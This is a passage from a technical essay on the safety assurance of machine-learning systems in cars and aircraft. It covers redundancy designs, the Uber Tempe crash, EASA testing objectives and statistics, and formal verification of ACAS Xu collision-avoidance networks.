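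Mobileye combines its systems with an arrangement it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback, for reasons given in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. If any one of three sensors can trigger braking, unnecessary braking triples. A majority vote fixes this, but it works only for yes-or-no decisions. If one system plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, there is no sensible way to average their plans.

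The Primary system therefore proposes a path, and the Guardian only assesses whether that path is safe. Mobileye explains that if the Guardian rejects the path, the car follows the Fallback system's path instead. A single failure can't cause a crash, because a bad path from the Primary does harm only if the Guardian accepts it or the Fallback's path is also bad, and a mistaken rejection does harm only if the Fallback's path is bad. A single cause can still lead to a crash if it makes two of the systems fail.

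In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes the system Nvidia sells to car makers, in which an end-to-end driving network runs beside a conventional safety system, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The system is available in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a driver still has to supervise it. For robotaxis, Nvidia describes rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that engineers have analysed and designed to stay within defined limits. *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system.

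Of the three, Nvidia's published design is the closest to Simplex, since it uses the kind of rules that people can read and test. The rules still depend on the perception software to locate pedestrians. If that software wrongly reports an empty road, even a perfectly predictable emergency brake will not activate.

### End-to-end driving

Tesla and the British company Wayve put much more of the driving into one network. According to a statement by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, reposted by Futu News, Tesla's network takes in camera pixels, sound, maps, navigation data and the car's speed, and outputs control commands. A network like this doesn't have to produce an intermediate list of objects that a checker could use.

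Elluswamy argues that human values are very hard to write down as rules and easier to learn from data. For example, whether a car should cross the centre line to give a wobbling cyclist more room depends on the oncoming traffic, the road and the cyclist. As quoted in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy also considers the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning poorly defined. A detector might output "pedestrian, 30 metres, walking" and leave out that the person is looking at a phone. Training a single network can preserve whatever details turn out to matter. Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

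Wayve's argument is more about cost. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that Wayve supplies many car makers and can't build a separate network for each application. It wants one general network that adapts quickly to all of them.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Mobileye has argued that such a system might soon drive for a few hours between failures, but that each further tenfold improvement gets harder. Both companies sell the alternative, and Tesla and Wayve have just as much interest in the opposite conclusion.

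End-to-end driving makes the safety argument harder. The earlier calculation set separate limits for pedestrians missed by the network and for failures of the planner and the brakes. In a purely end-to-end system, the company can't count missed pedestrians separately. It can measure only whether the car brakes, so it has to test the whole system against the combined limit. An RSS check also can't run unless the car gets positions and speeds from another source.

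Developers can train the network to report objects as well as produce steering commands, but they then have to show that the commands depend on the reported objects. A network might report a pedestrian correctly and still steer towards them. Engineers at Motional, another self-driving company, and researchers at MIT have worked on a related problem, using a method that translates a driving network's internal calculations into concepts that people understand. This could help engineers find out why a car stopped, but it wouldn't correct a failure to stop.

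Waymo and Nvidia both train networks end to end and put other software around them, so end-to-end training can be combined with safety checks. Whether a separate part, with its own perception, can overrule the network matters more than whether the network is trained end to end. A company that removes this part is relying on the network alone, and would need enough test data to show that the network is good enough without it.

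### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driving system was in control, an operator was in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and lit.

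The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported. She was then roughly 100 metres away, and by braking at a moderate 4 m/s², the car could have stopped in about half that distance. But the software kept changing its label for her, between vehicle, bicycle and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, it also discarded her previous positions each time, so it did not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

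The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 40 mph, but then did nothing for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary emergency manoeuvres, and they expected the operator to step in. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Because hard braking could no longer do that, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

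Braking at once would have greatly reduced the speed of impact. The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from her. If the brakes had immediately slowed it at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at roughly 10 mph. With a 0.3-second delay before the brakes worked, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking system because it was incompatible with the self-driving system, Streetsblog USA reported. The only remaining backup was the operator, who was watching a video on a phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and the unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

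The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. This finding is fair but incomplete, because the design had made the operator the only remaining protection. A network that changes its label for an object is an ordinary, predictable fault. Tracking software that kept the object's history would have tolerated it, and so would a simple rule to brake for any solid object moving into the car's path, whatever its label. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

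### What can take over

A car's fallback is usually to slow down and stop, ideally at the side of the road. Braking to a stop from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes less than four seconds, so the fallback system only has to work briefly and can be much simpler than the system it replaces. On most city streets a stationary car is more of a nuisance than a danger, but stopping isn't always safe, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out this kind of fallback manoeuvre.

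An airliner has to keep flying until it can land. If the runway-finding system fails during the approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again, but to land it still needs another source of guidance, a pilot who can see the runway, or enough fuel to reach a different airport. Over an ocean, the nearest airport may be three hours away, so the fallback has to work for that long and then be able to land the aircraft.

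Finding a backup for Airbus' vision system is particularly hard, because the airports it is meant for lack radio guidance, the obvious choice. If the system fails just before touchdown, there may also be no time to switch to a backup. Existing automatic landing systems for very poor visibility address this with enough redundant equipment to finish the landing after a failure. A vision system that lands an airliner by itself would need similar redundancy, because a monitor that only turns off the output, like the one for airport signs, would leave the aircraft without guidance.

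Both industries also use people as fallbacks. People are reliable when they have plenty of time and the decision needs judgement, such as choosing another airport or telling a stopped robotaxi how to get around a fallen tree. They are much less reliable when they have to watch a system that almost never fails and then react within a second or two. As the system improves, they get less practice at stepping in and are more tempted to look at their phones.

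UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping generally requires a car that has asked the driver to take over to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 30 m/s it travels 300 metres in that time, and it must drive safely throughout. This kind of human fallback can help when the system is about to leave its operating conditions, but not when it has just failed to detect a pedestrian.

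A pilot who is flying the approach and looking for the runway is a better safeguard than a driver who has been riding like a passenger, because the pilot already knows what is happening. But safety engineers shouldn't assume that the pilot and the camera fail independently. Fog hides the runway from both, and a pilot who has seen the system find the runway correctly 500 times may look less carefully on the next approach.

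## Testing the trained network on its own

Fallbacks and second channels can handle only a limited number of errors, so the company must measure how many the network makes. Under EASA's Issue 02, the company does much of this testing first on the development computers and then on the flight computer, before it integrates the network with the rest of the aircraft.

### Performance and requirements

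Under objective LM-09, the applicant measures the network's performance on the test set and reports it to the safety engineers. If the applicant uses a different measure from the one in its earlier predictions, EASA asks it to explain why. This makes it harder to switch late in the project to a measure that makes the network look better.

LM-10 adds tests based on the requirements. If every image in a runway finder's test set contains a runway, a network could do very well on the set and still report a runway in every picture of a motorway. If the requirements forbid such false reports, LM-10 calls for tests with pictures of motorways. The applicant also has to check that the tests cover every requirement.

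Test results also have to relate to a hazard. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assume design assurance level A and argue that analysing the network alone is not enough. For example, an average sideways error of one metre could come from small errors that cancel out or from a rare large one that takes the aircraft off the runway.

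A company that buys a trained network can rely on the supplier's documents, if they are good enough, for much of the evidence about training. It still needs its own test set and has to deactivate any functions it doesn't use.

### How much a test set can prove

Under LM-14, the applicant should use the test set to verify the generalisation bound from LM-04. The classic formula is no more useful for a smaller network if the training set shrinks in proportion. With a complexity of one million and ten million training images, it still allows a gap of 55 percentage points. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training images and 50% of its test images would satisfy this limit, so verifying it gives no useful evidence that the network generalises.

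Hoeffding's inequality gives the earlier limit of half a percentage point for 100,000 independent test images. The chance that the measured and true error rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), where N is the number of test images. Setting this bound to 1% gives an ε of about 0.005. The limit holds only if nobody used the test images to choose or adjust the network.

A margin of half a percentage point is still too wide for rare errors. If the network misses the runway in 100 of the 100,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the true miss rate. An exact calculation lowers the bound to about 0.13%, because it takes into account that rare events vary less. That is still 130 times the limit of one in 100,000 used earlier for missed pedestrians.

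For limits that low, the simplest test allows no misses. If the true miss probability is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n has to be about 3/p. For a limit of one in 100,000, this gives the 300,000 encounters mentioned earlier. Allowing one miss raises the number to about 474,000, and allowing two raises it to about 630,000.

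Even a good network can easily fail the test. A network that misses one encounter in 200,000 is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of passing. One that is ten times as good as required still fails about a quarter of the time. A company might then repeat the test with fresh encounters until the network passes. A network exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The company should therefore decide how many attempts to allow before it starts testing.

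These calculations also assume that test cases are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a set of NASA slides by Brat, describes keeping near-copies of training images out of the test set by assigning whole blocks of video to either the training set or the test set and discarding the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

The frames within each block still resemble each other. If an error typically lasts three seconds at 30 frames a second, 90 frames count as roughly one independent case. Then 100,000 frames amount to about 1,100 cases, and the margin grows from half a point to about five points.

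The most doubtful assumption is that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process in service. Brat considers this likely for predicting aircraft climb rates, where there is plenty of similar flight data, but not for identifying runways. In a related case, NASA built a series of test sets less and less like the training data and measured how performance fell. For a runway finder, the sets might show familiar airports first, then new ones, then new ones in winter. The results are more useful to an engineer than a precise limit that depends on a false assumption, though they don't give a guarantee.

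### How an average hides a weak condition

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 test images show low sun, and the network misses the runway in 10% of those and 0.2% of the rest. The overall miss rate is about 0.4%, which would pass a limit of 0.5%. But the network would still miss the runway in one frame out of ten when an aircraft lands into low sun. The overall results for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, similarly obscured its failures to detect men.

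LM-16, the check that testing is complete, calls for the network's performance across all pairs of operating conditions but doesn't specify how many images each pair needs. The earlier example of ten conditions with five values each has 1,125 pairs of values. Showing a miss rate below 1% for one pair, with 95% confidence, takes 300 images without a miss. If the team applied this test to every pair, about one in twenty pairs with a true miss rate of 1% would still pass by luck.

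We need about 1,000 images for each pair to be 95% confident about all the pairs at once. Each image covers 45 pairs, so 25,000 well-balanced, independent images could be enough, rather than over a million, if the network missed none of them. A company could afford that. Applying a limit of one in 100,000 to every pair would take about 25 million images, which is a good reason to set the strictest limits for the whole system.

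### Stability and robustness

Machine-learning papers often use "robustness" for what EASA calls stability, so a company and an inspector can agree that a network is robust but mean different things by it.

| What varies | EASA's term | Common term in machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or random starting weights | Stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) | Algorithmic stability |
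| Small disturbances, such as sensor noise | Stability of the trained model (LM-12) | Robustness, local robustness |
| Hard but real conditions, such as fog | Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) | Robustness to corruption or distribution shift |
| Tiny changes chosen to cause errors | Adversarial test cases (part of LM-13) | Adversarial robustness |

To test stability, the team can add realistic sensor noise to an image and compare the outputs. If the estimated distance to the runway changes from 1,000 metres to 1,002, the network is probably stable enough, but if it changes to 1,200, the network isn't. A network that always overestimates the distance by 200 metres is also stable, so the team has to measure accuracy separately.

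*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes RoMA, a statistical tool for testing a trained network. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs the network on them and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and calculates the probability that a random change would push the confidence in a wrong answer over a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one category and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in that average.

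On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact results, and RoMA took less than 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. This makes it practical for comparing networks, but much less convincing as evidence that errors are extremely rare. If none of 1,000 altered copies causes an error, simple counting shows only that the probability is below about 0.3%. RoMA gets smaller estimates by extending the normal curve beyond the data, and 1,000 samples are too few to check whether the curve is accurate for probabilities around one in a million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution.

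For LM-13, the team tests the network in conditions such as snow and fog. EASA also asks for images from outside the ODD, and for adversarial cases that don't come from the requirements but might disrupt the network. It suggests using an optimisation program to find such cases and adding them to the training data. It calls mathematical proofs promising for this objective but says they currently seem limited to the area around individual inputs.

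Passing LM-12 is no evidence that the network meets LM-13, because fog changes nearly every pixel, usually by far more than the small disturbances in a stability test, and can completely hide the runway's edges.

### The runway finder on test and in flight

Balduzzi and colleagues applied most of these steps to Daedalean's runway finder. To measure its sensitivity, they blurred squares in the runway images, placed patches at chosen points and recorded how the output changed. They also made heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the output, using landing approaches at Brno, Buochs and an airfield in Florida. Such maps can reveal that a network relies on a nearby hangar instead of the runway.

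The team measured how long errors lasted. Engineers need this information to work out how many independent cases a video contains. The team also compared the raw position estimates with two smoothed versions and tested how well a separate detector recognised unfamiliar images. Finally, they derived limits on the network's error in operation from the average and spread of its errors during development.

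In Florida, the system identified runways both in and outside its training data, according to the announcement published by AVweb (2022). The second flight took place in difficult light. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds, so its images were darker than what the people on board saw. A test set from a camera with automatic exposure would not have revealed this problem.

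Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures well. There were too few flights to establish a failure rate. The summary lists eighteen approaches and the appendix plots twenty, but even twenty without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 14%. The flights were mainly useful for showing that the camera, network and tracking software worked together on a real aircraft, and for exposing problems such as the dark images.

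### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is an attempt to adapt structural coverage to networks. It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test image. The idea is that a neuron that no test has activated might cause behaviour that nobody has examined.

High neuron coverage is too easy to reach. Suppose a network has a million neurons and each one responds to a random tenth of images. After 100 images, only about 27 neurons would remain uncovered. Real neurons don't respond independently, but a varied set of daytime images could still cover nearly all of them without including any fog. The score also doesn't measure whether the network's answers are correct, and the team can raise it by lowering the threshold for counting a neuron as covered.

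A stricter version could require the tests to activate every pair of neurons together. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and some of those pairs may never activate together on a realistic image. A team that tried to cover every pair might fill its test set with patterns that no camera would produce.

Neuron coverage is poor evidence that testing is complete. An uncovered neuron, unlike an uncovered line of code, usually has no link to a requirement, so an inspector can't tell whether it matters. The MLEAP project's trials didn't support neuron coverage as a measure of completeness either. EASA's completeness checks, LM-16 and IMP-12, count requirements and pairs of operating conditions instead of neurons. Neuron coverage may still help a team choose which new images to look at first.

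### Repeating the tests on the flight computer

Engineers often shrink a network before installing it. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, and quantisation stores the remaining ones with fewer bits. A network with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 100 megabytes at 8 bits, but each 8-bit weight can have only 256 values. If engineers choose what to prune by average accuracy, they may remove weights that matter only in snow. EASA therefore treats changes that affect the network's behaviour as part of training, so the team has to make them before the main tests.

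The same weights can give different results on different computers. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) explains that the result of ordinary computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Processors that do many calculations in parallel may not guarantee the order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when a detection is very close to its threshold.

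The Airbus researchers recommend fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers, so the order of addition does not change the result. They also favour field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one network. Their timing is more predictable than that of graphics processors, and inspectors can examine the whole design.

EASA expects formal verification to help check the conversion for objective IMP-06, but this may be too optimistic for large networks. Geyer and colleagues calculated a mathematical limit on the rounding error in ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. The limit tended to grow from layer to layer until it was too large to be useful, so they chose the number of bits by experiment.

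Comparing the converted network with the original is much easier than testing whether either is correct, because the images don't need labels. The team can run both networks on the same images and look for differences larger than the agreed tolerance. If they find none in three million independent images, they can conclude with 95% confidence that such differences occur in fewer than one in a million images. This shows only that the converted network behaves like the original, so it won't reveal mistakes that both networks make.

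For IMP-08 to IMP-10, the team then repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted network. IMP-07 covers differences between the development and flight computers, such as different mathematical libraries, and doesn't apply if the team does all the verification on the flight computer. For IMP-11, the team repeats the requirements-based tests, first on the flight computer and then with the real sensors and other connected equipment.

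These later tests can catch timing faults that stored images don't reveal. At 30 frames a second, the network has 33 milliseconds for each image. Suppose it normally takes 20 milliseconds but sometimes takes 60 because other programs are using the same memory. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers about four metres in 60 milliseconds, so a position that was correct when the image was taken is out of date when it arrives. Average processing time is therefore a poor measure, and the requirements have to cover the worst-case execution time, which is especially hard to establish for graphics processors.

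### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA's draft adds reinforcement learning, so a labelled test set will not always be enough. Such a set suits a network that finds runways, because each image has a correct answer. When a network has learned to steer by trial and reward, the effect of one command depends on the commands that follow, so testers have to judge complete manoeuvres. Testing the component then starts to resemble testing the whole system.

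The draft could also reduce the amount of evidence some applicants need. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The idea is reasonable, since a warning system can't prevent accidents until it is approved. But an applicant would need reliable figures for the network's errors to demonstrate the benefit, so it could not use the lower level to avoid measuring them.

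## Aircraft collision avoidance, where a network can be checked exhaustively

Networks for aircraft collision avoidance take only a handful of numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers can therefore put those numbers on a grid, run the network on every combination, and look up the right answer for each. By contrast, they can test a runway finder on only a sample of the possible images.

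### A table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA started ACAS X to replace it, partly because of drones and more crowded airspace. ACAS Xa gives airliners vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu can also give unmanned aircraft turn advisories. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

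The developers work out the advice beforehand and store it in a table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the calculation starts from a model of how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn. The calculation assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, because an advisory disturbs the pilot.

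Dynamic programming then works backwards through the encounter. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory to turn has a penalty of 10. One second before the aircraft pass, flying on carries a 1% chance of a near collision and turning carries a 0.2% chance. The expected penalty is 100 for flying on and 30 for turning, so turning is better. The program records 30 as the penalty for being in that position, uses it to compare the options one second earlier, and repeats this back to the start of the encounter. In flight, the system looks up the entries around the current situation once a second, interpolates between their scores and gives the best advisory.

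For horizontal advice, ACAS Xu uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It has five possible outputs: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes one table for each previous advisory. Each table has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB, more than the 512 MB of memory that Christensen and colleagues give for a recent flight management computer.

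Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables. Together they take up less than 3 MB.

The tables give these networks a complete specification, which is very rare. They already contain the right advisory for every state on the grid, so nobody has to label the data. The network only has to memorise a known table, so the usual rule about testing on unseen data doesn't apply. Christensen and colleagues therefore trained and tested theirs on the same complete set of states.

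Memorising the table is difficult. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 early networks with the tables and found that they agreed in 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. Some of the errors may be mild, such as a weak turn instead of a strong one, but the networks were least accurate where the advice matters most.

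### How a verifier proves something about a network

A network verifier is a program that searches for an input that makes the network violate a stated property, such as never outputting "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs, including those between grid points.

The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once its state is fixed, its output is a linear function of its input.

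For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1. One ReLU unit receives x, another receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. We might want to prove that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier first pushes bounds through the layers. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range doesn't settle the question, because it allows both units to output 1 at the same time, which can't happen.

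It then splits the problem into cases. If the first unit is on, x is positive, so the second unit is off and the result is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, the result is −x, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, and the proof needed only one split because fixing the first unit also fixed the second.

In a real network, the bounds and splits reduce the problem to a set of linear equations and inequalities. A standard solver either finds values that satisfy them all, which gives a counterexample, or shows that no such values exist.

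With n units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that delays splitting the problem into these cases. It temporarily allows some units to have inconsistent inputs and outputs, repairs them one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

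The number of cases to check can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units the verifier splits on. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units. Splitting on 30 of them gives up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion, although a verifier can usually rule out many of these together. In a network ten times larger, splitting on the same fraction of units would give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

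Newer tools can handle more than Reluplex could. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes several, including alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2024 using specially designed bounds and systematic splitting. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. The worst-case running time is still exponential.

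### What Reluplex proved about the early networks

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 networks:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The network never gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
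| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time |
| With large vertical separation, a weak left is followed by another weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Checking the first property took more than four days of computing. Checking the last one produced a specific input on which the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. This is probably the most useful kind of result for an engineer. The team decided the behaviour of the 35 networks that broke the second property was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. That explanation is plausible, but it means the property was a poor description of what the system should do.

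The team also tested local robustness around five points in one network. For one of these points, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the smallest disturbances could not change the advisory, and four hours for disturbances ten times as large. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, so the team could not guarantee that rounding errors never affected a proof.

More seriously, these properties cover one output at a time, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near collision to see whether the aircraft could have reached it from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these assumptions, they found encounters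 in which an aircraft following the early networks would have a near collision. The ten properties were therefore not enough to establish that the system was safe.

### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net corrects the network instead of proving it right. Engineers compare the network with the table in advance and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks this store first and uses the network only if the store has no entry. A less accurate network needs a larger store, but the combined output is the same.

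*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), the first study of this approach, covered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. The team divided the remaining variables (distance, direction and relative heading) into 304,000 boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, verifiers tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it matched one that the table gives there. A fast tool that uses only bounds settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another solver then took two to three days on the rest. Any box that failed went into the store.

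The team chose those speeds because they are usually the worst case, which is a reasonable argument but not a proof. Letting both speeds vary would produce about 36.8 million boxes, which would take the slower tools eight to ten months to check at the same pace.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method, running each network on every grid point and storing the errors. Their two systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, are simplified open-source versions of ACAS X.

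| | 2021 study | Christensen and colleagues, horizontal | Christensen and colleagues, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds | Fixed at 438 and 414 ft/s | Both fixed at 200 ft/s | Vertical speeds vary up to 100 ft/s |
| Networks | Several designs compared | 40 | 9 |
| What the team checked | 304,000 continuous boxes | 53,792 points per network | 4,053,465 points per network |
| Agreement with the table before correction | About 95% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
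| Proof between grid points | Yes, within the restricted slice | No | No |

The horizontal system's store has roughly 7,500 entries, and the vertical system's has about 810,000. Including their networks, the two systems take up 5 MB and 223 MB, so both would fit on the flight computer. The store makes up over 99% of the vertical system's size, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format could reduce the total to about 20 MB.

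The 2021 networks were also less accurate at short range. Only 15% of states within 5,000 feet call for "clear of conflict", compared with 95% of those beyond 10,000 feet. With a safety net, the short-range errors affect only how much data the system has to store.

### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues say the combined system gives 100% correct outputs across the whole discretised input space. This is true at the grid points. They checked every one, so there is no sampling error and no need for a generalisation bound.

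A real intruder will almost never be exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one before choosing an advisory. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had proposed this method, which ensures that the network only receives inputs that have been checked. But the advisory is then correct for the rounded position, which may not be the intruder's actual position. The horizontal grid has a direction every 9°, so rounding can be off by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 7,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of about 550 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision.

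The original table-based system interpolates between grid points instead, so it may give different advice. Suppose higher scores are better, and the table gives a left turn 10 and a right turn 9 at one grid point. At the next point, left scores 2 and right scores 8. An intruder 40% of the way between them is closer to the first point, so rounding to that point gives a left turn. Interpolation gives left a score of 6.8 and right a score of 8.6, so the original system would turn right.

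The 2021 study has an advantage here because its proofs cover every position inside a box. But its standard is fairly loose near the boundary between two advisories. In the about 13% of boxes whose corners have different advisories, the standard accepts any of those advisories anywhere inside the box.

Christensen and colleagues also argue that their check of every grid point meets EASA's objectives on stability and robustness. This is less convincing than their argument on generalisation. If the table gives opposite turns at two neighbouring grid points, a little sensor noise can reverse the network's advice, and both answers will still match the table. The check also can't show what happens if a faulty sensor reports the wrong position for the intruder.

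The simplified systems also leave out a lot. The horizontal one fixes the speeds of both aircraft at about 120 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion states per network instead of 53,792. Checking every state still looks feasible, because 40 such networks would take about 11 days at the 20 microseconds per state that they measured on a desktop processor.

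The size of the store could be a bigger problem. If the networks were still wrong on 0.35% of states, the store would need 168 million entries. At 21 bytes each, enough for five inputs and an advisory, that would be about 3.5 GB, and the compression would achieve very little. Better networks or a more compact format might solve this, but the 5 MB result may not scale up.

Finally, the system can only be as good as the table, because a safety net would reproduce any mistake in it. Jeannin and colleagues compared a version of the ACAS Xa table with regions in which they had proved each advisory safe, assuming that both aircraft fly straight apart from the climb or descent that the system advises. Much of the comparison supported the table, but they also found situations where following it could lead to a near collision. Some of these might be harmless, because their method rejects an advisory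 even if a later one would correct it. On the other hand, real intruders don't always fly straight, and Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres.

Boniol and colleagues found a related problem when they checked the ten Reluplex properties on the ACAS Xu tables themselves. Four of the ten failed for at least one previous advisory. For example, the tables don't always advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. This doesn't necessarily make the tables dangerous, since a weak right turn might be enough. But when a table violates a sensible-looking property, a verifier can't determine which of the two is wrong, so someone who understands flying has to decide.

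### What made this possible

Checking every grid point is practical only for a network with few inputs. The horizontal networks have three inputs, with 32, 41 and 41 grid values, and each further input with 40 values would multiply the work by 40. The size of the network matters much less because the team only has to run it, but size is the main obstacle for a verifier like Reluplex, which is unaffected by the number of grid points. Both approaches need a clear statement of the right answer, and a safety net needs that answer for every state. A network that detects runways or pedestrians in camera images meets none of these conditions.

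These conditions also make it easier to do without a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and merge branches that lead to the same answers. Each 944 MB table shrank to less than 3 MB, and the diagrams gave the same advisory as the original tables in every state. They were also faster on average than the early networks on every computer tested.

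The diagrams keep only the final advisory and discard the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when avoiding several aircraft at once. The networks in the 2026 safety nets also discard the scores, so they probably have the same limitation. For a single intruder, the diagrams seem better because they are small and exact and have no network errors to correct. A safety net makes more sense for a table that is too irregular to compress into a small diagram, if a network can learn most of it.

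## Why formal robustness proofs play a smaller role

The collision-avoidance networks have a handful of inputs and a table of right answers. A camera network has neither, so researchers who want to prove something about one usually choose local robustness. This means that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given image. Katz and colleagues define it like this:

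for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then argmax N(x) = argmax N(x₀)

Here x₀ is the given image, x is any other image, N is the network, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The distance ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε is the limit on that change.

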